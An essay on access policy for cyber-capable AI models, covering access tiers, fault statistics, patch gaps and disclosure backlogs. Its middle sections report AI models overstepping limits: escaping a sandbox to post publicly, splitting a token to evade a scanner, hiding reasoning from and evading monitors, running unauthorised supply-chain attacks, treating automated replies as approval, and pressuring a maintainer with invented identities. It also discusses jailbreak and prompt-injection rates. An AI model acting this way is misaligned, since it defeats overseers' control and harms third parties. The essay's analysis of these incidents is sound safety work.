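# Wide access to cyber-capable AI models: broader testing and faster defence against the gain to hostile states

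## The question and the background it needs

A cyber-capable AI model is one that can find and exploit flaws in software, or carry out stages of a network intrusion, with little human help. Such a model can help people repair software or break into it, so its developer has to decide who can use it. Supporters of wide access argue that more users would find more flaws and get them fixed sooner. Opponents argue that wide access would give hostile states' hackers the same capability.

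In April 2026 two American AI companies made different decisions about who should have access to their cyber-capable models. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company said that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors, and that defenders needed to act first. On 14 April OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised access to thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".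 In Hadas Gold's CNN report, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, likewise did not want to reserve the technology for "the Fortune 50".

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that some users should get more access than others, but they disagree about how many and about who chooses them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Anthropic said its eventual goal was to deploy Mythos-class models safely at scale, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports adding about 150 organisations to the initial group of roughly 50.

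### Two meanings of "tested by many users"

The claim that a widely used model is a better-tested model conflates two activities. Users test the model itself when they make requests its developer never thought of, connect it to unfamiliar tools or try to get past its filters. The developer then repairs the faults this exposes. Users also use the model to test other software, such as a web browser or a payroll system, and the people who maintain that software have to repair any faults found there.

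OpenAI relies on both in its April announcement, under separate names. It uses "iterative deployment" to mean putting a model into use to learn about its risks, including its weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards), and "democratized access" to mean giving defensive tools to as many legitimate users as possible.

The case for wide access needs at least one of two benefits, broader testing or faster defence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. They may also call for different kinds of access. A member of the public using a filtered model tests the filters, but those filters also block some of the work of finding software flaws. A security researcher with relaxed filters can search freely but learns little about how well the public version holds up. Both benefits should be measured by what the ten-thousandth user finds that the first fifty would have missed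 or found too late.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a hospital booking program accepts a patient's name over the internet. The program reserves memory for 64 characters but copies however many it receives. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. On day 0 a researcher notices it. To show that it matters, she writes a "name" of 200 characters. The extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and make the server run commands she chose. Her message is an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability.

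She reports the flaw to the program's maintainers, who publish a corrected version, called a patch, on day 40. One hospital installs it on day 45. Another has to test every change before applying it to a live system, and installs the patch on day 130. The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation on the machines at risk. It is 5 days for the first hospital and 90 for the second. After the researcher discovered the flaw, it stayed open for 45 days at the first hospital and 130 at the second.

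If a hostile group had also found the flaw and used it on day 20, neither hospital could have protected itself by updating, because no patch existed. That would make the flaw a zero-day. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. The "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in its April announcement are therefore discoveries, and the figure does not show how many of them anyone had attacked.

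Once the patch is published, an attacker can compare the old version of the software with the new one, see which lines changed and work backwards to an exploit, while the slower hospital stays exposed for another 90 days. A cyber-capable model can help people find the flaw, write the exploit and write the patch faster, but it cannot make that hospital finish its tests.

### The range of access

Developers can choose among several levels of access between keeping a model internal and releasing it publicly. The table lists them from narrowest to widest.

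| Level of access | Who can use the model | Who can monitor its use | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer's own staff | The developer | Nothing to recall, unless someone steals it |
| Partner-only | A short list of organisations that the developer chooses | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted | People and organisations that pass a check of identity and purpose, with fewer filters | The developer, with some blind spots | Yes |
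| General release with safeguards | The public, with filters on dangerous requests | The developer | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Only whoever runs the copy | No |

OpenAI warned in April that it may limit permissive models where it cannot see how they are used, such as when a customer's contract forbids it to keep any data or when a customer reaches the model through another company's platform. Withdrawing access also has limits, because a developer can stop further use of a hosted model but cannot take back an exploit that a user has already saved.

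One model can be offered at several access levels at once. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that by early May the company had released GPT-5.5, was supplying it to security teams through its trusted-access programme and was starting a limited preview of a separate cyber version. Levels also change over time. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme for qualifying security professionals and announced that its Glasswing partners would move into one of the tiers.

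The step to open weights differs in kind from the others. With a hosted model, the developer can tighten a filter, ban an account or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, notes that an open-weight release permanently removes these options. Anyone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing requests. AISI's testers got past occasional refusals by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

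### Two precedents

Security researchers argued for decades about a similar choice. In the 1990s many of them complained that software companies failed to act on private reports of flaws, and they began to publish full details for everyone, notably on the Bugtraq mailing list, founded in 1993. Companies answered that this helped attackers, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". Coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise. The finder tells the maintainers first and publishes after a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, set its deadline at 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team chose 90 days in 2014. This gives defenders a head start on one flaw at a time. It is hard to apply to a cyber-capable model, which can find flaws in many programs, so there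 is no single maintainer to warn or patch to wait for.

The precedent from AI itself is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt and an obstacle to outside research. In August, two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full-size model. The staged release therefore gave OpenAI some months of observation but much less exclusivity than the schedule implied. One important difference from 2026 is that the harm feared in 2019 was largely conjecture,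 whereas evaluators can now measure much of what a cyber-capable model does.

### What cyber-capable means now

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together, so AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones.

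The simulated network has about 20 machines across four subnets. The model starts with a foothold on the network but no login credentials. It has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

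Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best at the time, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It finished two of ten attempts in the first count, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and three of ten in AISI's May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In the same update, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten. With only ten attempts, two equally able models would differ by three or more finishes about one time in four, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the rise from no finishes at all.

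The simulated network has no defenders or defensive tools, and the simulation does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. It also begins after the attacker has got in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A harder test has since narrowed that uncertainty. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls, including automated protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful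 run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

In the test behind these figures, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, who cautioned that the test offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), he says it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British business networks unaided.

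AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which is the test condition that matters most to the dispute over access. The result shows what someone with an unfiltered copy could attempt. Members of the public use a filtered service, and how much less they could do with it depends on how well the filters work.

The security firm Irregular tested models on current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

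### Who the attackers are

"Hostile states" covers groups with very different needs. A well-resourced state employs its own vulnerability researchers, buys exploits and can keep a zero-day in reserve for years. A model mostly increases the speed and volume of its work rather than giving it a new kind of ability, but that is still useful. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC, in its annual report, expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

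Weaker states and their contractors have the motive and the official protection but few specialists, so they rent tools or reuse public exploits. A model could supply the expertise they lack, so their uplift (what an actor can do with a model beyond what it could do without it) may well be the largest. The same release could add little to a big intelligence service.

Criminals mostly want money, so they look for many badly maintained machines rather than one well-guarded target. The patch gap leaves plenty of these machines exposed, and a published flaw that many users have not yet patched is cheaper to exploit than a new one. Most criminals used to have little reason to spend money on zero-days, but that may be changing. In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, George Balston cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who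 were preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. Google judged with high confidence that they had developed it with AI's help.

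## What many users reveal about the model itself

A cyber-capable model's filters may let a hostile user get help that the developer meant to refuse, or the model may do something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer outside its task. OpenAI listed both dangers when it set out the safeguards that GPT-6 Astra needed before release. Supporters of wide access expect ordinary use to expose these faults sooner and more completely than a small group of testers can.

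### OpenAI's case for learning from deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest general statement of the argument. It contrasts two views of AI progress. In the first, very capable AI arrives in one leap, so a developer can only rehearse for it, and it makes sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2 this way. In the second, progress is gradual, so the developer learns from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Even so, the company said it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or a closed environment, or release only the tools that the model had developed.

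Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the burden of proof in the company's post, which he thought favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is stronger if, as OpenAI says, some faults show up only in wide use. A developer will then rarely have strong evidence of them beforehand, so a rule that requires such evidence to block a release will nearly always permit it.

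OpenAI restated the argument in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, this time with a case from its own testing. The company was trying out a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one experiment, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public contest it was working on told entrants to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up when they reached the same barrier.

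OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on this and similar failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That seems right, though the episode happened during limited internal use under close monitoring. It is a good argument for putting a model to real work before widening access, but it is not evidence that the public would have found the fault sooner. Anthropic could also cite it in favour of restricting access to a short list of partners.

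### The arithmetic of rare faults

The advantage of wide use is clearest for rare faults. If a fault appears with probability p in any one session, and sessions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in N sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to a fault that appears once in a million sessions. The last column assumes that someone recognises the fault and reports it to the developer in only one of every thousand appearances.

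| Sessions | Expected appearances | Chance that the fault appears at least once | Chance that the developer hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically certain | 9.5% |

A laboratory that runs 100,000 test sessions will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million sessions, while a service with 100 million sessions will produce it about a hundred times. But with poor reporting, the developer learns no more from those 100 million sessions than from 100,000 that testers watch closely.

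Many faults are far more common than one in a million. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these cases Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. At roughly one flag per 1,600 tasks, about 4,800 tasks are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so OpenAI did not need public use to learn that Astra misbehaves in this way. A one-in-a-million fault would have had only a 5% chance of appearing in the same simulation.

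A clean result is therefore weak evidence. If the simulation had produced no flags, OpenAI could have been 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 18,000. At that rate, 100 million sessions could still contain more than 5,000 failures. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Mila research institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

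### Diminishing returns

A real model has many faults, some common and some very rare. Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball analysed this situation for ordinary software in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (1999). They found that if testers repair each fault as it appears, the failure rate falls roughly as one over the testing time.

After N sessions, a fault with frequency p has escaped notice with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contributes p(1 − p)^N to the expected failures in the next session. Common faults contribute little because testers have almost certainly found and removed them, and extremely rare ones because they hardly ever occur. The contribution is largest when p is about 1/N, so most of the remaining failures come from faults that occur about once in N sessions. If faults are spread fairly evenly across the range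 from common to rare, their contributions add up to a constant divided by N.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 sessions after a given amount of testing. Ten times as much testing reduces this to once in 100,000, and a hundred times as much to once in a million. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as much testing as the previous one but removes a tenth as many failures per session.

The same result gives some support to wide access. When the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, about as many new failures appear between ten million and twenty million sessions as between one million and two million. Wide use therefore keeps revealing faults, though each batch takes longer to appear and affects a smaller share of users. The value of finding them depends on how serious they are. A one-in-a-million fault that gives an attacker a working exploit for a hospital's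 software matters more than a thousand clumsy refusals.

The calculation also assumes that the product stays the same and that repairs add no new faults. But developers replace AI models quickly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was on the open market, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Some of what users revealed about the first model carries over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which check a new model against the jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. But a new model also behaves in new ways, and the count of sessions for that behaviour starts again from zero.

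### From a fault's appearance to its repair

Users can only report faults they recognise, and a model's unauthorised actions can look like good work. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its result on GitHub, other contest entrants saw an effective method and used it in their own submissions. They had no way of knowing that the model was not authorised to post it. In another case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to fetch other systems' private solutions, so the model split the token to prevent the scanner from detecting it. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The model explained its purpose in comments to the user, but someone who leaves it running for hours may never read them.

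Automated monitoring can replace some of this human attention. OpenAI monitors all sessions in which the public version of Astra uses tools, looking for actions the user did not authorise. However, the OpenAI system card warns that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When instructed in tests to evade the company's internal monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. Developers may therefore notice a smaller share of faults as models improve, even if the number of sessions rises.

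Hostile users have every reason not to report a weakness they find. Suppose a set of filters has 1,000 weaknesses, and each turns up once in ten million sessions. A hostile group that runs 10,000 sessions can expect to find one. If honest users run a million sessions and report everything, they expose about 95 of the 1,000, so the developer has less than a 10% chance of having already closed the one the group found. With 100 million honest sessions, the developer would have closed practically all of them if users reported every sighting, but only about ten if they reported one in a thousand. The example also favours honest users by assuming that the hostile group tries things at random, when a group that searched deliberately would need far fewer attempts.

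The detection formula also gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of automated prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since one that fails tends to fail again, but blocking a high share of attempts is not enough when the attacker can keep trying.

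Developers can pay people to report weaknesses they would otherwise keep to themselves or ignore. In February 2025, 339 people took part in a public challenge to defeat a set of Anthropic's filters, and four of them got past all eight levels. OpenAI also uses models as attackers, which can make many attempts without public access. Their design and training limit how varied their attacks are, so for half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI used an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training.

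Once someone reports a fault, only a developer that hosts the model can fix it for every user. If the weights are open, an attacker who benefits from the fault will keep the old copy. Open weights also let outside researchers study and modify the model freely, and their findings can improve the next one.

### A few experts compared with many users

Experts look where they expect trouble rather than sampling sessions at random, which can raise p by several orders of magnitude. In 2025, specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the specialists first thought these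 flaws were useless to an attacker, then built an attack that succeeded about half the time. An ordinary user who stumbled on either flaw would probably also have thought it useless and stopped there.

AISI has also used small teams to test filters. Its testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. They needed several hours for a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way to bypass every system they tested. A few skilled people could therefore show, without millions of users, that the filters were getting stronger but could still be beaten.

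Small tests have also exposed faults that nobody was looking for. In July 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It found that in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious attempt, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither of the models involved was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. The public therefore could not have made this discovery.

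AISI then studied the same kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra under controlled conditions. It tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers (filters designed to block dangerous cyber activity) switched off. AISI counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

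The institute also tried stricter instructions that limited the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

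More users would not have helped here, because the behaviour was not rare. At a rate of 29.2%, there is a 97% chance of at least one completed attack in ten runs. The public lacked a suitable version of the model. If the filters on the public service stopped 99 in 100 of these attacks, users would see a completed attack in about 0.3% of comparable runs with Astra and 0.06% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could not tell how much of the result was due to the model and how much to its filters. AISI could also put both models in the same situation repeatedly because its targets were simulated, whereas users would have had to target real software projects.

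Public use can measure how often the model and its filters fail together on the tasks people really set, which AISI could not do. In December, after AISI's network test, OpenAI said that the institute had used a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, TRT Haber reported. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a test.

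Developers can get some of that realism without releasing the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised conversations from an earlier model's public use, kept the opening of each one and had a new model write the next reply. In tests on GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time, according to The Decoder. Wide use of a weaker model can therefore provide test material for a stronger, unreleased one. But the replay would miss some uses of a cyber-capable model, because people asked the old model only for things they thought it could do. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot repeat the exercise because the conversations are private.

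Much of the public evidence about unauthorised behaviour by cyber-capable models has come from tests and internal use. Besides AISI's July incident, OpenAI agents escaped an evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests. The evidence may come from these settings partly because developers and evaluators watch such runs most closely and often switch the filters off. This pattern gives little support to the claim that a developer must release a cyber-capable model widely to find its serious faults, though it does not establish that public use is free of such behaviour.

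### Records of use as a means of detection

A developer that hosts a model can look for attackers as well as faults to correct, because it accumulates records of who asked for what. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises several cases of misuse that Anthropic described in August 2025. One criminal used Claude to steal data and decide how much ransom to demand, another used it to build ransomware for sale, and North Korean workers used it to fraudulently obtain remote jobs at American technology companies. Later that year Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model.

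A single request to scan a network looks much the same whether it comes from a security consultant or a thief, but a month of requests may show a list of victims. The developer can then close the account and warn the targets. It can also respond less drastically. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is why OpenAI's plan for wider access, described in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), includes oversight and the ability to detect misuse. A hostile group that uses a hosted model risks revealing its methods and targets to the developer, a risk it would avoid by using its own software.

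The same records become harder to search as access widens. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 99% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Investigators have to sort through all the flags, and their mistakes may cut off legitimate defenders. Detection also tends to come late. In the extortion case, the criminal had used Claude against real victims before Anthropic disclosed it publicly. Companies publish cases they caught, so their reports don't show how many they missed.

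With open weights, the developer has no such records. A company that hosts a copy for customers could keep its own, but an attacker who runs the model on private machines leaves nothing for any AI company to inspect. Investigators then have only the attacker's traces on the victim's network.

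## Finding software flaws with wide access, and getting them fixed

Users can also use a cyber-capable model to find flaws in other software before attackers do. The case for faster defence depends on the repairs that wider access would bring, and repairs are harder to count than discoveries.

### Two pipelines for one flaw

Fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. Someone has to confirm and report the flaw, the maintainers have to write, test and ship a patch, and every operator has to install it. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine and a working exploit, which the published patch can help them build.

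Models speed up some of these steps far more than others. In the hospital booking example, suppose that models cut the wait for the patch from 40 days to 10, and the time an attacker needs to turn the patch into an exploit from 30 days to 4, while the hospitals test updates at their old pace.

| | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers publish the patch | Day 40 | Day 10 |
| Attacker finishes an exploit | Day 70 | Day 14 |
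| Faster hospital installs the patch | Day 45 | Day 15 |
| Slower hospital installs the patch | Day 130 | Day 100 |
| Faster hospital's exposure to the exploit | None | 1 day |
| Slower hospital's exposure to the exploit | 60 days | 86 days |

Both hospitals close the flaw 30 days earlier, yet the slower one spends 26 more days exposed to a working exploit. But if the attacker was already using the flaw as a zero-day, the earlier patch shortens the attack by 30 days at each hospital.

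Attackers exploit some flaws long before a patch exists and others after it is released. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, estimates that the mean time to exploit across both kinds is minus seven days, meaning that the first attack comes on average a week before the patch (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). Verizon found in 2025 that owners took a median of 32 days to repair flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and gateways that connect a network to the internet (cited in the same article).

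### What defenders found with Mythos

Mozilla announced in April 2026 that it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in its May update on Project Glasswing that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model already available to the public. Mozilla's result is unusually complete because Mozilla itself owns the code, wrote the patches and distributes the updates, which most copies of Firefox install automatically.

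The larger figure of over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities comes from the same update and is the combined total for about 50 initial partners after roughly a month. The internet-services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the false-positive rate was better than that of human testers. Anthropic said it could not yet give full details of the partners' findings without putting users at risk, so outsiders cannot check the total.

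Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. Of these, they confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Security researcher Patrick Garrity described a similar gap in the trade publication Dark Reading in September. He said Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while project maintainers put the share closer to 60%. Anthropic's 62.4% measures something different, because it comes from security firms and covers only findings that the model had already rated as serious. Both comparisons suggest that about a third of the model's serious ratings are too high. If the partners' ratings were inflated to the same degree, their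 10,000 serious flaws would fall to six or seven thousand, still a large number for one month.

The security company AISLE questioned whether such discoveries needed Mythos. It isolated the code containing one of Anthropic's headline finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and gave it to eight open-weight models. All eight spotted the flaw, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The test suggests that a patient user or attacker could find many flaws by running cheap models over code piece by piece. It does not show that the small models could have replaced Mythos, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than locating it in an entire operating system and discarding the false alarms.

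Another doubt concerns how well models can exploit software flaws. For the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether the model could turn known flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits, in an environment that lacked some of the browser's defences. Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos is here* reports 181 working exploits, against two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card gives the success rate as 72.4%, which implies 250 attempts. It also reports that almost every success relied on two bugs, both since patched, and that the rate fell below 5% without them.

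Mythos was therefore very good at exploiting two bugs and failed most of the time on the others. This weakens any claim that it could exploit whatever it found. It doesn't affect Mozilla's figure of 271, which counts discovered flaws that Mozilla fixed. It also offers defenders limited reassurance, because an attacker may need only one bug it can exploit.

### How much maintainers repaired

Anthropic keeps a public count of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November. Garrity's September analysis covered over 26,000 findings, of which about 10% had been disclosed and under 1% had a patch, according to ThreatCluster's *Darkreading Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability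 Discovery Bottleneck*, an automated summary of the Dark Reading article.

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched as a share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September (Garrity) | Over 26,000 | About 2,600 | Under 260 | Under 10% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Anthropic's own counts support Garrity's account and show a slow improvement since. By November the company had reported 13% of its findings, and maintainers had patched 1.7% of them. These percentages understate progress because they count every crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, whether or not anyone had checked it. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic also thinks it misses some repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

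Even so, patches lag far behind findings. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, or a little over three a day, while findings rose by about 90 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic sent them no more. Some of those reports are wrong or describe flaws that maintainers will reasonably choose not to fix, so the real backlog is smaller.

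Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can disclose flaws. The outside firms have to reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report that a maintainer can use. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it is also holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Faster checking would therefore still leave a backlog of flaws to report, and maintainers would have their own backlog of flaws to fix. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

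In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. Because the average covers only completed repairs, it is a poor guide to how long a typical flaw will take to patch.

The dashboard also tracks patches only until they are published. One of Anthropic's best-known discoveries was a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer builds the corrected library into an update and the owner installs that update.

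Companies that scan their own code have fixed flaws much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own software, which meant they didn't have to persuade volunteer maintainers or coordinate disclosure. Anthropic did not break the 2,100 down by severity, so many may have been minor. The result is still among the better evidence for wide access, because many organisations with a weaker model repaired more flaws in three weeks than open-source maintainers did in over six months of reports from Anthropic.

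### Reports without human review

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects with its strongest models and sends the results straight to the maintainers, without anyone checking them first. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports the company's reason, which is that its models had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and people had managed to check about 6,000. Some maintainers had asked to see everything without waiting, and Anthropic had already sent them about 5,000 unreviewed reports.

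Maintainers have to opt in to the scans. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, with a proposed patch where possible. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and can pause the reports. An unreviewed report does not start the usual 90-day countdown to publication, but the countdown may begin if Anthropic later validates the flaw through its ordinary process.

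The early reports were accurate. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, checked 97 serious findings from 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation described AI reports from about 18 months earlier as "appalling" but thought Anthropic's were as good as those from people, or sometimes better. If a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can run it to see immediately whether the flaw is real.

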